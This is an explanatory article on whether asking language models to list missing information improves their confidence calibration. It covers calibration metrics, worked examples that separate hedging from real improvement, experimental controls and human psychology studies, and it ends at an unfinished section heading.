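# Does asking language models to list what they do not know improve their calibration?

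## Confidence and calibration in people and language models

Confidence is the probability that a person or model assigns to its own answer being correct. Calibration is how closely that probability matches how often the answers are correct. When a well-calibrated person or model is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, 80% of them are correct. Psychologists have measured calibration in people for about fifty years and have mostly found overconfidence, meaning that people are right less often than they expect. More recently, researchers have run the same kind of test on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

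People are less overconfident when they write down what they do not know before saying how sure they are. It is easy to ask a language model to do the same. Suppose a model says the statement "The Sahara is the largest desert in the world" is false, with 95% confidence. When someone gives it the statement again and asks it to list the missing information first, the model lists two gaps (whether "desert" includes polar desert, and how big Antarctica is), answers "false" again and gives 70% confidence.

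Antarctica is a desert and is larger than the Sahara, so the answer was right both times, and 95% confidence was better than 70%. Had the answer been wrong, the drop to 70% would have been an improvement. A single answer therefore can't show whether the extra instruction (call it "consider the unknowns") helps, and neither can the fact that confidence fell. If confidence falls mainly on wrong answers, the list has done some good. If it falls on right and wrong answers alike, the model is hedging, that is, lowering its confidence without regard to which answers are likely to be wrong. Hedging can still bring an overconfident model's average confidence closer to its accuracy, so the average alone is weak evidence that the list helped. The question for language models is which of these happens.

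### Scoring confidence

Give each answer a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1, and an outcome $y$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the average of $y$. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy,

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i),$$

and a negative result means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this sum. A student who is far too sure about history and far too unsure about chemistry can come out at zero.

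Expected calibration error (ECE) stops most of the cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy inside each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, giving each bin $b$ a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b\rvert$$

Lower is better, though the result depends somewhat on how many bins the researcher picks.

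Neither number measures discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

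The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum(p_i-y_i)^2$, so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Three invented quiz-takers show how these differ. Each answers ten questions and gets eight right. Ann says she is 80% sure of every answer. Ben says he is 100% sure of six answers, all of them right, and 50% sure of the other four, two of them right. Cara gets the same questions right as Ben and is also 100% sure of the same six, but she says she is 90% sure of the other four.

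| | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.100 |
| Cara | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.875 | 0.164 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but she only needs to know her average score to achieve that, and her confidence doesn't help identify her two mistakes. Cara's Brier score is slightly worse than Ann's, but her confidence is more informative. Anyone who learns from her past quizzes to read her 90% as 50% gets the same numbers as Ben's. Correcting confidence with a rule fitted on other questions is called recalibration. It can't help Ann because she gives every answer the same confidence.

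The Brier score equals reliability (the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within bins) minus resolution (how far the accuracy of the bins spreads around the overall accuracy) plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. That gives 0 − 0 + 0.16 for Ann, 0 − 0.06 + 0.16 for Ben, and 0.064 − 0.06 + 0.16 for Cara. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applies this split to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reports that their stated confidence was systematically too high and had low resolution. Because of the last term, a more accurate model usually gets a better Brier score even if its reliability and resolution are no better.

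On a four-choice test, someone who guesses at random and always says 25% has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private questions to 15 models, and five of them did worse than that guesser. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. A quarter of the questions asked for things no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models gave 25% confidence on these questions but picked the right option far more often than that, so the missing information had made them underconfident.

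Crude recalibration can improve calibration while making confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each stated confidence with the share of right answers among earlier answers of similar confidence. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), it cut the ECE of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.076 to 0.004, which is nearly perfect, but it also cut the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.575, presumably because most answers ended up with much the same number.

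### Getting a figure out of a model

The obvious way is to ask. Researchers call the result verbalized confidence, whether the model gives a percentage or a phrase like "fairly sure".

Researchers can also measure confidence using the probabilities a model computes as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it computes a probability for every candidate before it picks one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "C" can serve as confidence in option C. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem with this method when the model reasons before answering. If its reasoning already contains "therefore the answer should be C", the model will almost certainly write C next, so the probability of C is little evidence that C is right. Many companies also do not disclose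 these probabilities.

A third option is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. This takes more computation and measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten looks certain. Training may not fix this problem. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy. On subjects far from the training questions, the predictions tracked the consistency of a model's answers instead of their accuracy.

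*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities measure different things, and that no method is best in every case. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, agreement among ten answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones slightly better than stated confidence did for Gemini 2.5 Flash (AUROC 0.810 against 0.785), but much worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.749 against 0.851).

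Calibration also depends on whether a model is asked for its confidence along with its answers or separately. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used one prompt to ask for the answers to ten questions and another to ask only how many of the ten the model could get right. On expert-level chemistry, this reduced GPT-4o's ECE to 16.1 points, from 48.5 with a plain request for answer and confidence. On college biology, where Llama 3 70B got 90% right, the same change raised that model's ECE from 1.4 points to 17.1. A general lowering of confidence would produce this pattern of better calibration on hard questions and worse calibration on easy ones. It doesn't fully explain the results, though, because GPT-4o's estimates also followed difficulty more closely. The method is still limited, since a single estimate for ten questions cannot show which answers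 are wrong.

Language models seem better able to tell which questions they get right after they have answered them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after solving, and the later ratings were more accurate in this sense in most subjects. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 before answering, exactly chance, and 0.791 afterwards.

### The hard-easy effect

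Michael and colleagues used verbalized confidence for their main results. They preregistered the study, committing to their analyses in advance, and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Four are ordinary tests: true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ), logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and reading comprehension from the SAT. A fifth, HaluEval, supplies answers, about half of them false, and the model only has to give the probability that each is right. They created the sixth, LifeEval. Over all six, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

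That nine-point gap hides a great deal of variation. These are the figures for two OpenAI models, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-4o, right | GPT-4o, confidence | o3, right | o3, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school logic | 36 | 86 | 97 | 82 |
| True-or-false trivia | 85 | 93 | 86 | 83 |
| SAT reading | 93 | 79 | 98 | 76 |
| Science questions | 97 | 92 | 98 | 83 |

GPT-4o was very overconfident on the logic puzzles and clearly underconfident on the reading test. The logic puzzles were easy for the reasoning model o3, and it was underconfident on them too. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier.

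Logic puzzles and reading passages differ in more than difficulty, of course. LifeEval gets around this by asking the same question in easier and harder versions. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at which they will die, then states how likely it is that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For a guess $g$ and a margin of $r$ years it is

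$$\sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\,q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of living to age $i$ and $q_i$ the chance of dying at that age. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the real figure was 9.6%. With twenty years they stated 80.5% against a real 92.0%.

Ten of the eleven models guessed successfully at least 53% of the time, close to the best possible rate of 56.8%, so the models differed almost entirely in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the question, while DeepSeek-R1's tracked it closely. Stated confidence correlated with the real probability at 0.94 on average for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

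Some of that lead may come from memory. The life tables are public, and an automated judge found clear use of their actual values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in none from Claude Haiku 3. Claude Sonnet 3.7, also a reasoning model, had only one such response and still did well, so memory can't explain the whole lead. In cleaning the data, Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped the 54 responses in which a model had expressed doubt without being asked, in words like "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

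The hard-easy effect can mislead anyone testing "consider the unknowns". Almost any prompt that lowers confidence will appear to improve calibration on a hard enough test and worsen it on an easy one.

Michael and colleagues propose something close to that instruction. They cite a 2017 study by Daniel Walters and colleagues, which found that people become less overconfident when they consider what information they lack. They suggest that prompts for reflection and self-criticism might do the same for models, but leave the idea for future work. Several of their own prompts asked for brief reasoning first, with "special consideration to how confident you should be", and the models stated the 88% figure after that prompting.

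### Newer models

Those 11 models are old by late 2026. Calibration figures for their successors come mostly from tests designed for other purposes, and not all of these figures show overconfidence.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about four decades of land change in satellite images. On questions that a model could answer by calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 71%, and GPT-6 Astra was right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. Both were underconfident, Claude Opus 5.5 much more so. The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with AUROCs from 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.85 for GPT-6.1 Terra.

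Other tests show a split between developers. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated their own scores on programming tasks, which differs slightly from estimating the probability of being right. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its scores, typically by more than ten points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on questions about financial documents. When given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. When Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, it averaged 94.5% and was right 95% of the time. The test has only 41 distinct questions, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the overconfidence is probably smaller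 than it looks.

Language models still have large calibration errors on very hard questions. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the top entry in November 2026 had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39 points. Early entries had errors above 80. This measure is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models of the time answered incorrectly, so we would expect overconfidence from the hard-easy effect alone.

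A prompt that lowered a model's stated confidence by ten points on every answer would bring GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence closer to its accuracy on Sánchez's documents, but move Claude Opus 5.5's further from its accuracy on the satellite questions. It would not help anyone pick out the wrong answers in either case.

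## Telling better calibration from more hedging

A worked example shows which measures would reveal hedging if a list of unknowns lowered a model's confidence.

### A worked example

A model answers 200 questions. On the 100 easy ones, its stated confidence is always 90%, and it gets 90 right. On the 100 hard ones, its stated confidence is always 80%, and it gets 50 right. Its accuracy is 70% and its average confidence is 85%, so it is overconfident by 15 points.

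Someone then asks it to list the missing information before giving its confidence, and average confidence falls to 70%. Here are three ways this could happen, all with the same answers as before:

| | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 15 points | 15 points | 0.215 | 0.738 |
| Every answer drops by 15 points | 0 | 15 points | 0.1925 | 0.738 |
| Easy questions stay at 90%, hard ones drop to 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.738 |
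| Easy questions stay at 90%, 50 hard ones stay at 80% (40 right), 50 drop to 20% (10 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.827 |

Overconfidence falls to zero in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart.

ECE shows no improvement from the uniform cut. The easy and hard questions each make up half the test. Without the list, confidence matches accuracy on the easy half and is 30 points too high on the hard half, so the average gap is 15 points. After the uniform cut, confidence is 15 points too low on the easy half (75% against 90% accuracy) and 15 points too high on the hard half (65% against 50%), so the average gap is still 15 points.

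For a group of answers that share a confidence $p$, of which a fraction $a$ are right, the Brier score is $a(1-p)^2 + (1-a)p^2$. The four rows therefore come to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no list:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.09 + 0.34) = 0.215\\
\text{uniform cut:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.1125 + 0.2725) = 0.1925\\
\text{hard cut to 50\%:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.170\\
\text{hard questions split:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.125
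\end{aligned}
$$

where the first number in each bracket is for the easy half and the second for the hard half.

AUROC compares each of the 140 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. Without the list, the right answer has the higher confidence in 90 × 50 = 4,500 pairs (an easy question answered correctly against a hard one answered wrongly). Another 90 × 10 + 50 × 50 = 3,400 pairs are ties, which count half:

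$$\frac{4500 + 1700}{8400} = 0.738$$

The next two rows change the numbers but leave easy answers above hard ones, so every comparison comes out as before. Splitting the hard questions changes the order. There are now 90 × 50 + 40 × 40 = 6,100 wins and 90 × 10 + 40 × 10 + 10 × 40 = 1,700 ties:

$$\frac{6100 + 850}{8400} = 0.827$$

### Three grades of result

The weakest result is a uniform shift, which is pure hedging. It still improves the Brier score here, from 0.215 to 0.1925, so a better Brier score doesn't rule out hedging. The score improves only on the hard half, from 0.34 to 0.2725, and worsens on the easy half, from 0.09 to 0.1125.

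A better result is for the prompt to make a correction that recalibration could also make. Anyone with a graded record of the model's earlier answers could see that the answers it gives 80% confidence are right only 50% of the time, and could get the third row of the table without asking for a list. A prompt that makes this correction is still useful when there is no such record. But it doesn't help anyone find the 50 wrong answers to the hard questions, because the model gives all its answers to those questions the same confidence.

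The best result is new information about which answers are wrong. Among the hard questions alone, the split raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.80. No recalibration rule could do this, because all 100 answers started at 80% confidence and a rule would change them all to the same new value.

A prompt can also remove information from a model's confidence estimates. If the list led the model to give 70% confidence every time, it would, like Ann, have perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. Its Brier score would still improve slightly, from 0.215 to 0.21.

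*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) uses psychologists' terms, "metacognitive sensitivity" for discrimination and "metacognitive calibration" for calibration.

### Step-by-step prompts and causal graphs

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, August 2026) contains a real case of calibration improving while discrimination gets worse. The researchers tested 12 open-weight models on six published causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. For every ordered pair of variables, they asked each model whether the first directly causes the second and how confident it was. With five styles of prompt, this took about 2.5 million queries. One prompt defined the two variables, and another added an instruction to think step by step before answering.

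On a graph about the risks and benefits of a Covid vaccine, the step-by-step prompt cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-72B from 0.012 to 0.004. Kumar and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so these figures correspond to typical gaps of about 11 and 6 points. The model's AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.664, and its Brier score barely changed, from 0.059 to 0.057. Good calibration is easy to achieve on this graph. Only 26 of its 380 pairs have an arrow, so a model that always answered "no" with 93% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated.

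Kumar and colleagues found no prompt that was best across models and graphs. They conclude that prompting can bring confidence closer to average accuracy without making it more informative. Their own example, a smaller model called Gemma-4-E4B, is less clear-cut because its AUROC also improved. On the Covid graph, its ECE fell from 0.590 to 0.009 with the step-by-step prompt, and its AUROC rose from 0.342 to 0.661. On two other graphs, its ECE also fell steeply, but its AUROC rose only to 0.423 and 0.382. Both values are below 0.5, so its confidence still tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

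An AUROC that far below chance suggests a mismatch between what the model meant by confidence and how it was scored. The prompt with definitions specifies confidence "that A directly causes B", while the step-by-step prompt just says "Confidence". A model that is sure there is no arrow could sensibly reply "No, 5%" to the first and "No, 95%" to the second. The scoring would treat that 5% as very low confidence in a correct answer. A third prompt supports this interpretation. It doesn't request reasoning, but its worked examples make the meaning clear by pairing a "No" with 90%, and it also cut Gemma-4-E4B's ECE sharply on two of the three graphs. The step-by-step template also puts the space for reasoning after the confidence, so the reasoning may not have come first.

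The prompts also changed the answers. Averaged over the six graphs, Qwen2.5-72B found 68% of the true arrows when told to think step by step, up from 38%. But it also drew many more false ones, and the edits needed to correct its graphs rose from 0.084 to 0.198 per pair. On a graph about liver disease, its ECE fell from 0.025 to 0.001 and its AUROC rose from 0.474 to 0.649, but its Brier score worsened from 0.095 to 0.125, probably because it made more mistakes, which the Brier score penalises even when confidence is well calibrated. Confident errors also became more common across all 12 models. For the most common kind of pair without an arrow, the share that got a "yes" with at least 80% confidence rose from 12.1% to 21.5%.

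### Keeping the answer and the question fixed

A test of "consider the unknowns" can avoid both problems by keeping the answers fixed. The model answers every question once, and the researcher saves and grades the answers. The researcher then gives the model each question with its saved answer in a new prompt. In one condition the model states its confidence immediately, and in the other it lists the missing information first. Because the answers and grades are identical, any difference in the scores must come from the stated confidence.

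The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model a question, four options and its own previous answer, then has it choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A request to list what it does not know could go just before that choice, with little other change to the prompt.

Because this design freezes the answer, it can't show whether listing unknowns before answering leads the model to a better answer. Researchers would have to measure that separately, as a change in accuracy.

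Showing a model its own answer again seems to have little effect on its stated confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), doing so changed the average by at most 2.2 points in any combination of model and test. Wording matters more. When Kim and Kang supplied correct answers to trivia questions, stated confidence was 11.4 points higher for the standard form of an answer than for an accepted alternative. Both conditions therefore need to show the saved answer word for word.

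The prompt that asks for a list and the plain prompt also need to present the answer as coming from the same source. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. If the request for a list said "the proposed answer" and the plain request said "your answer", confidence might be lower with the list for that reason alone.

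The conditions being compared should also ask for the confidence rating at the same point. Like *Beyond Calibration*, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a gain from rating an answer afterwards, though the gain was usually modest. If one condition asked for a list and a rating after the answer, and the other asked only for a rating before it, some of that gain would be wrongly attributed to the list. Both conditions should also use the same response scale, because stated confidence can change with the scale, which Dai and Wang (2026) study in *Rescaling confidence*.

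Measurement alone can change which confidence method looks better. Kim and Kang fixed the answers, grades and stated confidence of five open models on four question sets, and changed only the text that came before each answer when they measured its token probabilities. After the bare question, these probabilities averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.568. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, they averaged 0.732 and had an AUROC of 0.757. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence had the higher AUROC.

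That rise in AUROC is twice the one in the worked example, even though no answer changed. Most of it came from the instruction in the prompt, and little from where the answer began. This is a problem for using token probabilities to test "consider the unknowns", because the list also adds text before the answer. Other choices had smaller or less consistent effects. A stricter rule for marking answers correct changed the ECE gap between the two methods by 0.181 when Kim and Kang read the probabilities after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Using different formulas for ECE changed the gap by at most 0.027.

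Freezing the answers also makes it easier to tell whether two AUROCs differ. With 200 questions, the AUROCs in the worked example, 0.738 and 0.827, each have a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. Because both rows score the same answers, the errors largely cancel, and the margin on the difference of 0.089 is only about 0.03. Kim and Kang recommend reporting paired intervals of this kind, and a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE.

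When researchers can't keep the answers fixed, AUROC is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how good the model is at the task. Psychologists address this with a measure called meta-d′, which estimates how good someone would have to be at the task to produce their confidence ratings if those ratings used all the evidence behind their answers. Meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, the standard measure of skill at telling two things apart, so researchers can compare the two directly.

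### A constant shift and recalibration

Two of the controls need no further queries to the model. The first is a constant shift. If the list lowered average confidence by 15 points, the researcher subtracts 15 points from every confidence stated without the list and scores the result. In the worked example, this gives a Brier score of 0.1925. If the confidences stated with the list score no better, there is no evidence that the list did more than lower confidence overall.

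Recalibration is a harder baseline to beat. The recalibration rule has to come from questions outside the test, because fitting and testing it on the same questions would make it look better than it is. In the example, recalibrating the original answers brings their Brier score to 0.170. Lowering confidence on the hard questions to 50% gives the same score, while splitting them gives a better score of 0.125.

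The fairest comparison also recalibrates the answers given with the list, using a separate rule. Kim and Kang found that a rule fitted to token probabilities after one prompt did not carry over to another, so a rule fitted without the list may well be wrong for confidence stated after it. If both conditions are well calibrated after this step, any remaining difference in Brier score is mostly a difference in information.

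The type of rule matters. Histogram binning, as the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash showed, can give many answers the same number and lower AUROC, which would make the baseline too easy to beat. A smooth rule that always increases avoids this. Kumar and colleagues used one called temperature scaling on the models' token probabilities. Their questions have two possible answers, and the model computes a raw score for each. If the chosen answer leads by $d$, its confidence at temperature $T$ is

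$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A higher temperature moves every confidence towards 50%. But for any positive $T$, an answer with a larger lead still gets more confidence, so the answers stay in the same order. Raising the temperature lowered the ECE and Brier score of Gemma-4-31B and left its AUROC nearly unchanged, as expected from a correction that adds no new information.

### Filler lists and swapped lists

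Beating recalibration would show that the prompt produced new information, but not that the gaps the model listed were the cause. Writing anything gives the model more text to work from, and a doubtful tone in the request may affect its confidence regardless of what it writes.

A filler list tests whether the content of the list matters. The model writes a list of the same length on something neutral, such as other ways of phrasing the question, before it states its confidence. If the filler improves calibration as much as the list of unknowns does, the improvement did not come from naming unknowns.

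Irrelevant text probably affects stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question in tests of 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All three, even criticism, raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the models' token probabilities. If filler raises confidence in the same way, comparing the list of unknowns only with a plain prompt would understate how much the unknowns lower confidence.

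This evidence is of limited use here because Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with token probabilities, which are an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right, and supplied the extra text themselves instead of having the model write it. They also told models to make their stated confidence reflect those probabilities, and found no significant improvement. The prompts mostly changed how the scores were spread out. For instance, when the examples in a prompt all showed the same confidence, the models' scores bunched together and carried less information. So if the request for a list comes with a sample response that ends in "70%", the plain request and the filler need the same sample.

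A swapped list is a stricter control. The researcher takes a list the model wrote for one question and puts it before the confidence request for another. The swapped list has the length, format and doubtful tone of a real one, but its gaps relate to a different question. In the Sahara example from the introduction, the model would read a list of unknowns about, say, the longest river before rating its answer about deserts. If its confidence then separates right from wrong answers as well as it did with the original list, the model wasn't using the content of that list.

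The swapped-in list has to be plausible. Kim and Kang tried a similar swap with answers. When they replaced a model's answer with the correct answer to a different question, stated confidence averaged 18%. When they used another model's wrong answer to the same question, confidence averaged only 5.6 points lower than for the correct answer, and it was identical in 46% of pairs. Models seem to react much more strongly to an obvious mismatch than to a believable error. A list about rivers might therefore lower confidence just because it is out of place. A list about another geography question of similar difficulty would be a better test.

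Matching the difficulty also matters because models may write longer lists for harder questions. If the swapped lists came from random questions, a model's own lists could lead to better calibration than the swapped ones just because their length was a clue to difficulty.

Researchers should also try several wordings of the request for a list. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tried ten wordings of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", on 11 models. On two of their tests, stated confidence typically varied by only one or two points across wordings when the answer kept its meaning. Small changes in wording may therefore not matter much, but a model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would also be stable across wordings. The models' confidence hardly responded to the answer. On the same two tests,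 answers with different meanings differed in confidence by only 3 and 7 points more than answers with the same meaning did.

Changing the confidence request itself had a larger effect in *Look It Up* (2025), which compared two versions of the request on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. The two sets of scores were highly correlated (0.84 to 0.88), but about a quarter of the variation in one set was unexplained by the other. These correlations do not show whether one version gave lower confidence throughout, which a test for hedging has to measure.

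### Easy and hard questions

The last control is to report results for easy and hard questions separately. One reason is the hard-easy effect. A uniform cut in confidence harms calibration on easy questions, and a single average can hide that harm.

AUROC needs the same treatment, because a model can get a good AUROC just by recognising hard questions. Xia and colleagues show this with a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question has a chance $p$ of being answered correctly, with $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simulated confidence is $p$, so all ten answers to a question get the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. This confidence has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

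The second figure follows from a short calculation. Right answers come more often from questions with a high $p$ and have density $2p$, while wrong answers have density $2(1-p)$. The chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one is

$$\int_0^1 2p\left(\int_0^p 2(1-q)\,dq\right)dp = \int_0^1 (4p^2 - 2p^3)\,dp = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Within any one question, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

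Knowing which questions are hard helps someone decide which answers to check, but "consider the unknowns" is supposed to do much more than that, by giving a reason to doubt a particular answer. The original model in the worked example has the same limitation. Its AUROC of 0.738 comes entirely from being more confident on easy questions, and within each half its AUROC is 0.5. If that model had started with 85% confidence in every answer, a list that only made it more confident on easy questions would have raised its AUROC from 0.5 to 0.738. The list would have added new information and beaten any recalibration of the uniform 85%, but that information would be about the questions rather than the answers.

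A researcher can sort questions by difficulty using how often other models answer them correctly, or how often the same model does over many separate attempts. Sorting by the grade of the saved answer wouldn't work, because the easy group would contain only right answers and the hard group only wrong ones, so neither group would have both kinds to tell apart.

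## People asked for reasons they might be wrong

Psychologists were asking people for reasons their answers might be wrong long before anyone tried "consider the unknowns". One such instruction, "consider the alternative", asks for reasons in favour of an answer the person did not choose. Walters and colleagues later compared it directly with listing unknowns. The early experiments lack most of the controls described above, but some of their published figures are detailed enough to apply a few of them now.

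### Reasons for and against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, recruited 73 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and asked them two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Each person first answered ten questions in the ordinary way, choosing an answer and giving a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right.

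For ten more questions of similar difficulty, they began by filling in a two-by-two table with every reason they could find for and against each answer. Gut feelings and vague memories counted. They rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, and only then chose an answer and stated their confidence. These are the results for the 68 people who used the probability scale properly:

| | No reasons | Reasons listed |
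|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.009 | 0.018 |

The reliability figures correspond to typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 15 and 7 points. Koriat and colleagues called the calibration with reasons among the best they had ever observed. The improvement was about as large as two of them had achieved elsewhere with 11 training sessions of 200 questions, each followed by feedback.

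Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, but 4.0 of those came from people getting more questions right and only 2.3 from lower confidence. This split is uncertain, because the fall in confidence was statistically significant and the rise in accuracy was not. People listed their reasons before choosing an answer, so listing them may well have helped some people choose better.

A constant shift can't explain the result. Taking 2.3 points off every confidence stated without reasons would have lowered the Brier score only to

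$$0.246 - 2(0.023)(0.091) + 0.023^2 \approx 0.242.$$

Answers of 50% became more common and answers of 100% became less common, while people used the values in between about as often as before. So they did not lower every answer by a similar amount.

Recalibration accounts for more of the improvement. A perfect recalibration rule would bring the reliability term to zero, leaving Brier scores of 0.224 without reasons and 0.203 with them. Higher accuracy accounts for 0.012 of the remaining 0.021 difference, and better resolution accounts for 0.009. Neither change was statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that listing reasons helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

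A second experiment tested which reasons mattered. This time 200 people chose an answer first, then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each, and then stated their confidence. The people who wrote a supporting reason make a rough equivalent of the filler list, since they did extra writing without looking for mistakes. Each group answered 30 questions in the ordinary way and then 30 with reasons:

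| Reason written | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Against the answer | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

People who wrote a reason against their answer had significantly better reliability, and no other change in the table is significant. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people normally neglect evidence against their answer, and that asking for a supporting reason has no effect because people have already thought of one.

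Reliability improved by 0.006 both when people gave a reason against their answer and when they gave one reason for it and one against, so those two groups differ mainly in that only one result was statistically significant. Average confidence fell by less than a point in every group. Where people argued against their answer, most of the fall in overconfidence again came from higher accuracy, presumably because some of them changed their minds and crossed out their first choice.

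Many people found it hard to argue against themselves. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons, though the improvement was still significant with them included. Koriat and colleagues also had 44 new people write one reason for each option before choosing, and found no improvement in calibration.

A bigger doubt is that, in the first experiment, people who wrote down a strong objection to their answer were about as confident as people who wrote down a weak one. Koriat and colleagues added up the strength ratings for each kind of reason and compared the totals with confidence. Confidence rose with the strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56) and against the rejected one (0.37). It had no relation to the strength of the reasons for the rejected answer (0.03) or against the chosen one (0.00).

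Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for objections lowered people's confidence in general, while they still used the supporting reasons to decide how sure to be about each question. That is close to hedging. But this explanation may understate the effect of the objections. People tend to choose the answer with the stronger case, so a strong reason for the rejected answer will often come with an even stronger one for the chosen answer, and a simple correlation could then hide the objection's effect.

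Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, two of the three authors, later raised a similar doubt about the whole field in *Categorical Confidence*, written with MacGregor. They observed that few procedures had reduced overconfidence, and thought the successful ones might only have suggested to people how to change the numbers they gave, without improving their sense of how much they knew.

### Considering the opposite

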